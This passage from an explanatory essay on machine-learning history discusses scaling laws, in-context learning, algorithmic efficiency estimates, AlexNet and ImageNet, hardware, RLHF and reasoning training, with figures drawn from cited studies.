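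Chinchilla's result has held up well. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, other groups have reproduced the finding that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the original paper's model sizes were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that this made no meaningful difference to the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters. The formula can still be improved. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted Kaplan's and Chinchilla's types of formula to models with a single ratio, then used them to predict results for models with other ratios. Kaplan's explained about 50% of the variation and Chinchilla's 78%. *Skaling* (2026) combined features of the two and roughly halved Chinchilla's error within the range of one set of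 training runs, but was only slightly better on the most distant predictions.

Developers no longer treat 20 tokens per parameter as a target, because that ratio accounts only for the cost of training. A smaller model costs less to run, so for a popular model it makes sense to train a smaller one on more text than the ratio suggests. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) adds the cost of use to the calculation and notes that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens. One of them has 70 billion parameters, like Chinchilla, but was trained on more than ten times as much text.

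### Does the model learn from the examples?

A few-shot prompt could help in two ways. The model might learn a new rule from the examples, or it might only use them to identify a task it already knows. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls these task learning and task recognition. For example, a few film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" are enough to identify the task as judging sentiment, which a model will have seen many times in pretraining. It could then label a new review correctly even if it ignored which label went with which review.

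Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this by replacing the correct labels in prompts with random ones. They used six language models, including GPT-3, with two prediction methods and up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, putting 16 examples in each prompt. Accuracy usually fell by only 0 to 5 points, whereas random labels should have ruined performance if the models were learning the rule from the pairings.

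Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly convey the possible answers, the kind of text and the format.

Random labels are a weak test of learning, however, because with two possible labels, about half of the random ones will be correct by chance. When the researchers made every label in the prompt wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification. It still did better than with no examples, so recognition accounted for part of the benefit. But a model could already have known all of these tasks, so the tests don't show what it would do with a new one.

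*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested several families of models, including GPT-3, with swapped labels, so that positive reviews were marked "negative" and negative reviews "positive". A model that only recognized the task would keep using the words in their normal sense. Small models did this, but large ones could follow the swapped labels. Large models could also learn meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", where recognizing the task can't reveal which label means "positive".

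Examples in a prompt do not fully override what a model learned in pretraining, though. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models were usually significantly worse at following swapped labels than normal ones. Correct labels can also matter in ordinary tasks. When *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) used examples similar to the question instead of randomly chosen ones, giving those similar examples random labels significantly reduced performance on almost every data set.

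The case for recognition has some theoretical support. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved that if pretraining text is a mixture of many tasks, a model can pick out the relevant one from a modest number of examples. In their setting, the model identifies the task more than it learns it. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, found that examples bring out text the model has memorized, and that when examples help, performance correlates closely with the amount of memorized text. This is only a correlation, and it can't explain success with arbitrary new labels.

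More recent work has found both processes inside the models. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, identified separate attention heads for each. Recognition heads move the model's internal state towards the possible answers for a task, and learning heads then turn it towards the correct one. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) describes internal states that carry a task with them. When researchers copy one of these states into the model as it processes a new prompt, the model can do the task without instructions or examples.

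*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reproduced two mechanisms in small Transformers. One is a form of induction head, an attention head that finds earlier appearances of the current token and uses what came after them. The other is a circuit that summarizes the prompt to identify its task. When the training data was varied enough, the second circuit could also handle tasks that were not in that data, so recognizing tasks and learning them are less distinct than people in the debate assumed.

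Large models seem to both learn new tasks from the examples in a prompt and use those examples to recognize tasks they learned in pretraining, in proportions that depend on the task. In 2020, Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 must have learned translation in pretraining but picked up artificial tasks from the prompt. When they inserted random symbols between the letters of a word, GPT-3 recovered the original 8% of the time with only an instruction and 67% of the time with examples. This is good evidence that examples can do more than indicate which task to do, though such puzzles are far simpler than most of what people want from a language model.

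### What GPT-3 changed

GPT-3 showed that a single pretrained model could do many tasks from a prompt, sometimes as well as systems built for one task. The ideas behind it were older. The paper's contributions section credits Alec Radford with first showing few-shot learning in language models, and Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant model would keep improving. But nobody had tested in-context learning systematically or at such a scale, and GPT-2's scores gave little reason to expect it to compete with fine-tuning.

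The result also changed what laboratories built. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a meeting of researchers, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data. Several expected still larger models to continue the trend. By early 2022 other companies had trained models with 178, 280 and 530 billion parameters. All three used about 300 billion tokens, which Hoffmann and colleagues attribute to the example of GPT-3 and the 2020 scaling laws. Language models were already growing quickly before GPT-3, but its successors followed it closely enough to repeat its main mistake, which was training on too little data for its size.

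Much of the approach survives in 2026. Developers still begin by training a Transformer, or a close relative, to predict the next token, and use scaling laws to plan expensive runs. People still tell models what to do in a prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this lets someone with a smartphone adapt a model on distant computers without training it. Prompting has also become more sophisticated. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, describes chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples include intermediate reasoning steps, and a later version that needs only the instruction "Let's think step by step".

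GPT-3's specification has dated quickly. Current models train on many times more text and read prompts hundreds of times longer than 2,048 tokens. Most large ones use a mixture of experts, which runs only part of the model for each token. Kimi K3, for example, has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses fewer per token than GPT-3 did. Developers also rarely release a model straight after pretraining, because instruction tuning, human feedback and reasoning training make it far more useful. Brown and colleagues had already written that scaling up prediction alone would probably reach a limit, and suggested learning the training objective from people, using reinforcement learning and adding images.

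## How much of the measured progress came from each advance?

Language models have improved because developers used more compute and found better methods. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by estimating how much compute each new method saves. They found one very large saving, from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, and many small ones, including Adam's. The estimate for the Transformer depends on extrapolating from tiny models, and estimating compute savings gives no sensible value for backpropagation or GPT-3.

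### Compute-equivalent gain

Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an old one. If an LSTM needs 7.7 × 10¹⁸ operations to reach a certain loss and a Transformer needs 10¹⁷, the Transformer's gain is 77. A gain below 1 means the new method needs more compute than the old one.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that by 2019 the most efficient image classifier could match AlexNet, the 2012 classifier, with one forty-fourth of the compute. Such results depend heavily on the accuracy target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved in less than one month.

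*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate for language models. They collected results for 231 models and fitted a formula like Chinchilla's, but let each parameter and training token count for more every year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total reduction in compute of about 22,000-fold, or a little over 14 halvings.

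Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive. Their data showed no gain as large as 10,000, and their formula can't separate better algorithms from better training text. They estimated the Transformer's own gain at 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 45.7), about 20% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that the formula treats all models from the same year as equally advanced. If laboratories with better methods felt less need for large datasets, the fit would understate the value of data and overstate yearly progress. Controlled experiments give an exponent of about 0.37 for data, while Ho and colleagues got 0.04. Roughly, this makes their yearly rate nine times too high. Because the rate compounds, dividing it by nine would reduce a total of 22,000 to about 3.

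Whitfill's calculation is rough, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The bias would also be in the opposite direction if the laboratories with the most data had the best methods. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks severalfold gains each year are likely, because different methods and individual case studies support that conclusion.

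### One change at a time

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained new models instead of collecting old results. They started with a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. This is an easy target, since a model with that loss typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 200. The figures here are from their November 2026 revision.

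| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary positions instead of sines and cosines | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU in the feed-forward block | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization, instead of layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | Less than 1.05 |
| AdamW instead of Adam | About 1 |

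No single change doubled efficiency, and the gains overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues built a model resembling the 2017 Transformer by reverting the normalization, positions, feed-forward block and learning-rate schedule together. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. When they included the move from LSTMs, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. They attribute the difference to modern components working well together, so that removing only one reduces efficiency more than it otherwise would.

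Other studies suggest further gains of about 2x from mixture of experts, 3x from better data and 1.6x from better tokenizers. Multiplying these by 7.9x gives about 76x, far short of 22,000x.

### A gap that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to the best losses of each family. For compute C, the 2017-style Transformer and the LSTM gave:

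L(Transformer) = 1.9 + 74.9 / C^0.089

L(LSTM) = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

The 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows because its exponent is larger. Setting the two formulas equal shows that the LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or about C^1.33, to match a Transformer trained with compute C. The Transformer's gain therefore grows as C^0.33 and roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. It is about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and reaches about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. The modern Transformer had an exponent of 0.093, so the refinements since 2017 hardly changed the exponent.

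For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. At that scale, moving from an LSTM to a Transformer gives a 352-fold gain if developers follow the 2020 advice on model size from Kaplan's group. Switching to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data multiplies that gain by 3.7, and changes whose gains do not depend on scale multiply it by another 2.6. The total gain, calculated from the unrounded factors, is 3,360-fold.

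Because gains multiply, their logarithms are what add up. Two successive gains of 10 make 100, for example, and each has a logarithm of 1, or half of the total of 2. The same calculation gives the shares here:

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Changes that do not depend on scale | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
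| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore make up 88% of the gain. This could explain why Ho and colleagues found such steady progress. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines that developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025's scale than in 2018, a method like Ho and colleagues' will measure a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though nobody has improved them.

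The gain of 352 comes from the whole architecture, not from attention alone. The Transformers also had residual connections and normalization, while the LSTM had only one layer and so no stack for residual connections to cross. Gundlach and colleagues trained both families with backpropagation and AdamW, so the figure doesn't include any gain from either method.

### How reliable is the total?

In their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Gundlach and colleagues put the total for the same period at 6,930, about twice the revised figure. Their sensitivity analysis varies the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. The total then ranges from 485 to 35,860 if the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOPs stay as measured, and from 17 to 2.16 million if those losses can shift as well. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the measured progress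 in these tests, so that conclusion is firmer than any particular total.

Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the estimate for 2023 assumes that a straight trend continues over another five orders of magnitude. The slopes might change over that range.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues used a single layer because two layers did worse at every size they tried, but one layer may not be best in a model thousands of times larger. They also found very little research on scaling up LSTMs, while Transformers have had years of tuning. They acknowledge that better LSTM settings could shrink the gap or change the slopes.

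However, the training sequences were only 128 tokens long. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) attributes the Transformer's better scaling to its use of long contexts, which such short sequences hardly test.

The Transformer's estimated gain of 352 is relative to a generic LSTM of a kind available in 2012, and it might also be much smaller against a modern recurrent network. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that xLSTM, a recent redesign of the LSTM, performs better than a Transformer for the same compute. Its recurrent operation needs less computation than attention, so the model can have more parameters within the same compute budget.

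The choice of reference also affects the rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2, so its growth rate is zero. The order of events matters too. If developers had balanced size and data from the start, the move to Transformers would have been credited with a combined factor of about 1,300, and the correction would not appear in the table.

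Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* questions whether the gain from mixture of experts is fixed at 2. It cites one study that estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOPs and another that estimates 20 at 10²⁰, and in both the gain grows with compute. If either is right, the Transformer's estimated share of the total is too high, but the case for scale-dependent progress is stronger.

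### Other measurements

Two other estimates of the Transformer's gain in compute efficiency come from translation. According to Ho and colleagues, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain over the 2014 LSTM translator. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) arrived at a 20- to 50-fold gain by dividing compute figures from the 2017 Transformer paper, but they compared the Transformer with ensembles, which need several times as much compute as a single model. In a stricter comparison, the base Transformer beat a single ConvS2S network on German translation with about a third of the compute, which implies a gain of at least threefold.

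Sanderson and colleagues also trained GPT-2-style models with about 50 and 110 million parameters. Layer normalization gave a gain of 1.84 in the smaller model and 1.42 in the larger one, and rotary positions gave 1.87 and 1.35. Both models were much larger than those Gundlach and colleagues used, but the gain from each component was still below 2.

Better data may have mattered more than recent changes to the models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined seven published model recipes with seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. They compared scores on ten fairly easy tests because losses on different texts are not comparable. The newest data gave a 12.0-fold gain and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold gain. Using both gave a 15-fold gain over six years, or about 1.57-fold a year, which is less than the 44-fold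 gain expected from multiplying the two. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, so the experiment doesn't test the move from LSTMs to Transformers. It does support the finding that refinements since then save little compute in small models.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that Gundlach and colleagues show "conclusively" that algorithmic gains have been greater at large scales, but their experiments were too small to be conclusive. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from published test scores, had too little data to check whether gains depend on scale.

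### What compute-equivalent gain can't measure

Compute-equivalent gain is based on the number of operations, not how long they take. A recurrent network that performs as many operations as a Transformer gets the same score, even if it takes far longer to train. The measure therefore excludes the benefit of parallel training, which motivated the Transformer's design.

It also undervalues methods that make large runs possible. Patel and Han argue that the main contribution of recent model research was to keep training stable and affordable as models grew, which small experiments can't show. Adam may be an example. Gundlach and colleagues trained the SGD model in batches of 64 sequences, or about 8,000 tokens, and found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD when batches exceeded 128 sequences. With batches of millions of tokens, like GPT-3's, Adam's advantage could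 be much larger than a factor of 1.67.

The compute gain from an advance is undefined if the old method stops improving before it matches the new one, because no amount of extra compute would close the gap. Residual connections may be such a case. The plain networks of 2015 got worse with depth and might never have matched the 34-layer ResNet.

Backpropagation's contribution is hard to measure for a different reason. The estimate depends on what replaces it. At GPT-3's size, nudging one parameter at a time would take nearly 60 billion times as much computation, but nobody would train a network that way. Developers would look for a method that needs less computation, such as evolution strategies, and there is no pretraining run at GPT-3's scale to show how well that would work.

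### Three senses of importance

These results differ because "important" can mean several things. A method is indispensable if training would fail without it or a close equivalent. It brings a large efficiency gain if it saves much of the compute that earlier methods needed. It is hard to replace if later alternatives do not match it. The table applies each sense to the five works.

| Work | Indispensable? | Efficiency gain | Hard to replace? |
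|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Yes, for pretraining large networks | Enormous over nudging, unknown over a realistic rival | Yes |
| Residual connections | Nearly, for very deep networks | Undefined where plain networks stop improving | The basic idea is, the exact form is not |
| Adam | No | 1.67 in a tiny model, perhaps more with large batches | No |
| Transformer | No | About 77 in 2017 and 352 in 2023, both uncertain | Partly |
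| GPT-3 | Not a component | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Backpropagation is arguably the hardest of these advances to do without, but the decomposition attributes none of the progress to it because every model in the comparison uses it. Residual connections are almost as hard to do without in very deep networks. Their alternatives, from Highway Networks to hyper-connections, still carry earlier outputs forward in some form.

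The Transformer produced the largest measured gain of any architectural change, but language models existed without it. It seems partly replaceable, since recurrent layers have taken the place of much, but not all, of the attention in some large models. Adam is useful but has several competitive substitutes, including Muon and Lion.

None of these senses fits GPT-3, and its recipe was inefficient. By the Chinchilla formula, a model with a better balance of size and data could have reached the same loss with about a third of the compute. Ho and colleagues compared GPT-3 with a 2012 recurrent network and attributed 81% of the improvement to more parameters and data, and 19% to using them more efficiently. Compute-equivalent gain is designed to exclude that increase in scale, so it doesn't measure what Brown and colleagues achieved.

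## Which results left off the list have as strong a claim?

The usual five papers leave out AlexNet, the image classifier that convinced most computer-vision researchers to adopt neural networks, and the data and chips that made it possible. They also leave out the later stages of training that turn a language model into a useful assistant, such as those used for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model trained on people's preferences. A list of papers can't easily include data or chips, but it could include AlexNet and InstructGPT, which both have papers.

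### AlexNet

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in the annual ImageNet contest and won by almost ten percentage points. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists a top-5 error of 16.4% for their network, AlexNet, and 26.2% for the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo. The often-quoted 15.3% is for an AlexNet entry that used extra training pictures. The table adds later winners from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

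| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A system with hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | A system with hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

Without AlexNet, the best score in the 2012 ImageNet competition would have been slightly worse than the year before, though the organisers had changed some of the categories.

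AlexNet, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), had 60 million parameters and five convolutional layers. It used ReLU and dropout, and Krizhevsky trained it on two Nvidia graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. Convolutional networks, ReLU and training on graphics cards already existed. In *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (2025), written for the Computer History Museum, the historian Hsu credits AlexNet with being the first to combine deep networks, a very large dataset and graphics processors.

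Other researchers followed AlexNet almost at once, and the evidence that it changed a whole field is at least as clear as the evidence for any of the five works. Nine of the 18 teams in the 2013 classification contest beat its error rate of 16.4%, and by 2014 all the top contestants relied heavily on convolutional networks. Hsu writes that almost none of the leading computer-vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all did afterwards.

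The main rival for the credit is DanNet, which Dan Cireşan built in Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, trained convolutional networks on graphics cards and set records on three image datasets, including a 19.51% error rate on CIFAR-10. That August, according to Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), the group won a traffic sign recognition contest with an error rate of 0.56%, about half the human rate. Schmidhuber (2021), in a piece titled *2011*, counts four contest wins between May 2011 and September 2012, all before AlexNet's. He adds that ReLU and dropout, which DanNet did not use, helped AlexNet but were not needed to win contests.

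Hsu says DanNet had less influence because its results were on smaller datasets. This is only partly true. The traffic sign dataset was small, with 26,640 training images, but Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, also used 938,679 images of handwritten Chinese characters. The ImageNet contest had only about a third more images, and the Chinese characters had almost four times as many categories.

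The kind of image probably mattered more. The characters were small and centred, while ImageNet's photographs were the sort computer-vision researchers worked on. In Communications of the ACM, one former sceptic recalls telling Hinton that only results on the field's own real-world datasets would be convincing. AlexNet therefore had the larger effect, although DanNet came first.

GPT-3 is on the list for what it demonstrated, and anyone who includes it for that reason has to explain why AlexNet doesn't qualify. The best argument for leaving AlexNet out is that 2026 language models contain little of its design. ResNet improved on it within three years, and residual connections are still in use. But judging papers by how much of their design survives would also exclude GPT-3.

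### The ImageNet dataset

Fei-Fei Li began the ImageNet project in 2006 to collect pictures for every noun in English. Her group found the pictures online and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label them. By August 2014, ImageNet contained 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories. The ImageNet contest used only 1,000 of the categories, but PASCAL VOC, the earlier contest that inspired it, had just 20, with fewer than 20,000 pictures in 2010.

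ImageNet supplied enough labelled data to train a network as large as AlexNet. Its competition also gave every team the same training pictures and the same test, with the answers withheld, so researchers could compare designs. *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits progress mainly to this competition, arguing that a big labelled dataset is not enough by itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that beating the best score on a benchmark has become the main way to justify a new method in machine learning.

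Moritz Hardt makes the broader case for benchmarks in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Hardt accepts most criticisms of benchmarks, including that developers learn to exploit quirks in the data, but points out that rankings have held up surprisingly well. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, matching ImageNet only in size, and trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although their accuracies were different.

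This result supports the benchmark but weakens the claim of the particular dataset. The contest was identifying better networks, not just networks that suited Li's pictures, so another collection of the same size might have served as well. But no other group had built one, and Li started the project against conventional wisdom.

ImageNet explains less about language models. Predicting the next token needs no human labels, so pretraining doesn't depend on a dataset like ImageNet. Benchmarks still matter for comparing language models, but Hardt finds them less reliable than ImageNet was. Developers can't control how much test-like material each model was trained on, and adding weak models to a multi-task benchmark can change the ranking of the top models.

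### Graphics processors and software libraries

Engineers designed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw three-dimensional scenes, but they also suit training neural networks, which mostly involves multiplying matrices. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a programming system that made its GPUs much easier to use for work other than graphics.

Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber estimated that a good desktop processor in 2011 was more than 60,000 times faster than one from 1991, and that a GPU was another 50 to 100 times faster. One of their networks for handwritten digits took almost 14 hours to train on a GPU. By their figures, it would have taken one to two months on the 2011 desktop processor and roughly 5,000 to 10,000 years on the 1991 one. Backpropagation had been well known since 1986, but nobody in 1991 could have used it to train networks of this size.

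Software removed another obstacle, the work of writing and checking training code by hand. In 2011 Cireşan and colleagues wrote separate GPU programs for the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight updates. They checked the derivatives computed by a CPU version against the effects of small changes to the parameters, then checked the GPU version against the CPU version. Changing a network's design could mean repeating some of this work.

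Theano, a library that University of Montreal researchers presented in 2010, automated the backward pass and generated code for CPUs or GPUs. PyTorch, which Facebook released publicly in 2017, records operations as a program runs, then works backward through the record to compute gradients. According to WildML, a programmer can now write AlexNet in a few lines of PyTorch.

No single library has a strong claim, because researchers have moved between several without much trouble. Theano's developers stopped adding major features in 2017. GPUs are harder to do without. Nvidia's products are replaceable, since Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs. But TPUs also do matrix multiplication in parallel, and chips that do this are about as indispensable to current AI as backpropagation.

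The jury of the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering gave hardware and data equal standing with algorithms. The prize went to seven people (QEPrize, 2025). Four of them, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, John Hopfield and Yann LeCun, developed neural networks. Jensen Huang and Bill Dally of Nvidia won for hardware, according to the Engineering Council's *2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize honours machine learning champions* (2025), and Fei-Fei Li was the seventh winner. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Modern Machine Learning innovators win 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering* (2025) calls algorithms, hardware and datasets the three pillars of the field.

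Hinton is the only one of the seven who wrote any of the five papers. An engineering prize is more likely to recognize work on chips than a conference award for papers is, so the choice doesn't prove that hardware mattered more. It does show that the answer depends heavily on whether the judges are choosing papers or people.

### Did compute decide which ideas won?

Two well-known essays argue that hardware influenced the history of AI more than lists of ideas suggest. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) claims that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, building researchers' knowledge of a problem into a program helps for a while, but as computers get cheaper, simpler methods that can use the extra power do better. His examples include chess, where deep search beat programs based on human understanding of the game, and speech recognition,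 where statistical methods beat hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later, in *A Better Lesson*, that the human knowledge had only moved to other parts of the work. He points out that people design convolutional networks to recognize an object anywhere in a picture, and that people also choose the architecture, label the data and design special chips. Brooks wants to count this work, and the electricity, as part of the cost of a solution.

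Sutton mentions convolution too, but as an example of how little knowledge modern networks contain. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, later trained Transformers to classify images with almost no built-in knowledge about how images are arranged. With only ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, the Transformers did worse than ResNets of similar size, but with 300 million they did slightly better. These results support both Sutton's claim that learning could replace the built-in knowledge and Brooks's claim that this would take a lot of resources.

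Sutton's bitter lesson also fits the finding that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. But both architectures are general methods that learn from data, so a researcher in 2017 could not have used the lesson to choose between them, and someone still had to design the network that made better use of compute.

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is deep learning, most of whose algorithms existed decades before suitable chips did. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores in a system that learned to recognize cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs. A more recent example is capsule networks, a 2017 design for processing images that runs reasonably well on ordinary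 processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs.

The Transformer may also benefit from hardware that favors it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimized for Transformers could lead developers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which starts with noise or blanks and refines a whole passage over several steps.

The main difficulty with this argument is that it is hard to test, as Hooker acknowledges, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. Hardware and research also influence each other. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can shape hardware by developing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which creates a market for those chips.

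Recurrent networks provide a partial test of Hooker's argument. As it predicts, they returned to some of the largest models once researchers found versions that train in parallel. But those models still need some attention layers for recall, so fitting the chips was not the only reason the Transformer succeeded.

### Training after pretraining

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which often isn't what the user asked for. Given a question, GPT-3 might produce an answer or a list of similar questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) changed this in three stages.

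First, they paid about 40 people to write good answers to prompts and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Next, these workers ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict the rankings. For a preferred answer with score r₁ and a rejected one with score r₂, its loss is:

L = −log s(r₁ − r₂)

where s is the logistic function. Scores of 2 and 1 give the right order a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. Reversing the scores raises the loss to 1.31. In the last stage, the language model wrote new answers and reinforcement learning adjusted its parameters to raise their scores. A penalty kept it close to the fine-tuned model, since it might otherwise have learned to produce odd text that the reward model happened to like.

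People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. The extra training for the largest version of InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

These figures measure how well the answers suited people, mostly on requests from OpenAI's customers. They don't show that the small model knew as much as GPT-3. The method also had predecessors, including a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which used human comparisons to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. Both objections apply equally to GPT-3, which didn't invent few-shot learning and did poorly on many tests. InstructGPT's approach was the basis for ChatGPT, released later in 2022.

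Reasoning training came next. It rewards a model for correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding, and the model learns to write out long chains of intermediate steps. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI (2024) tested its o1 model on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics contest. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74% on average, while GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training, solved 12%.

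OpenAI published few details, but DeepSeek (2025) described its method in *DeepSeek-R1*. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each a reward, r. The method then compares each reward with the others in the group:

A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is 1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. In an experiment called R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied this method to a pretrained model without giving it worked solutions, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The finished R1 model, which was also trained on some worked examples, scored 79.8%.

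The best counterargument is that this training mainly draws out abilities models already have from pretraining. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. The models with reasoning training did better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved as many problems or more. In the models tested, training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

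Reliability matters a lot in practice, though, because someone who asks a model for a proof or a working program usually can't sift through 200 attempts to find the good one. Leading developers now use both kinds of training, and an account of 2026 models that covers only pretraining leaves out much of what users notice.

### Image generators and Go

Many of the best-known image generators use diffusion models. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel added noise to pictures over 1,000 small steps and trained a network to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. The network had residual connections and some attention layers, and the researchers trained it with Adam. A history of image generation would therefore keep most of the usual five papers but would probably replace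 GPT-3 with this one.

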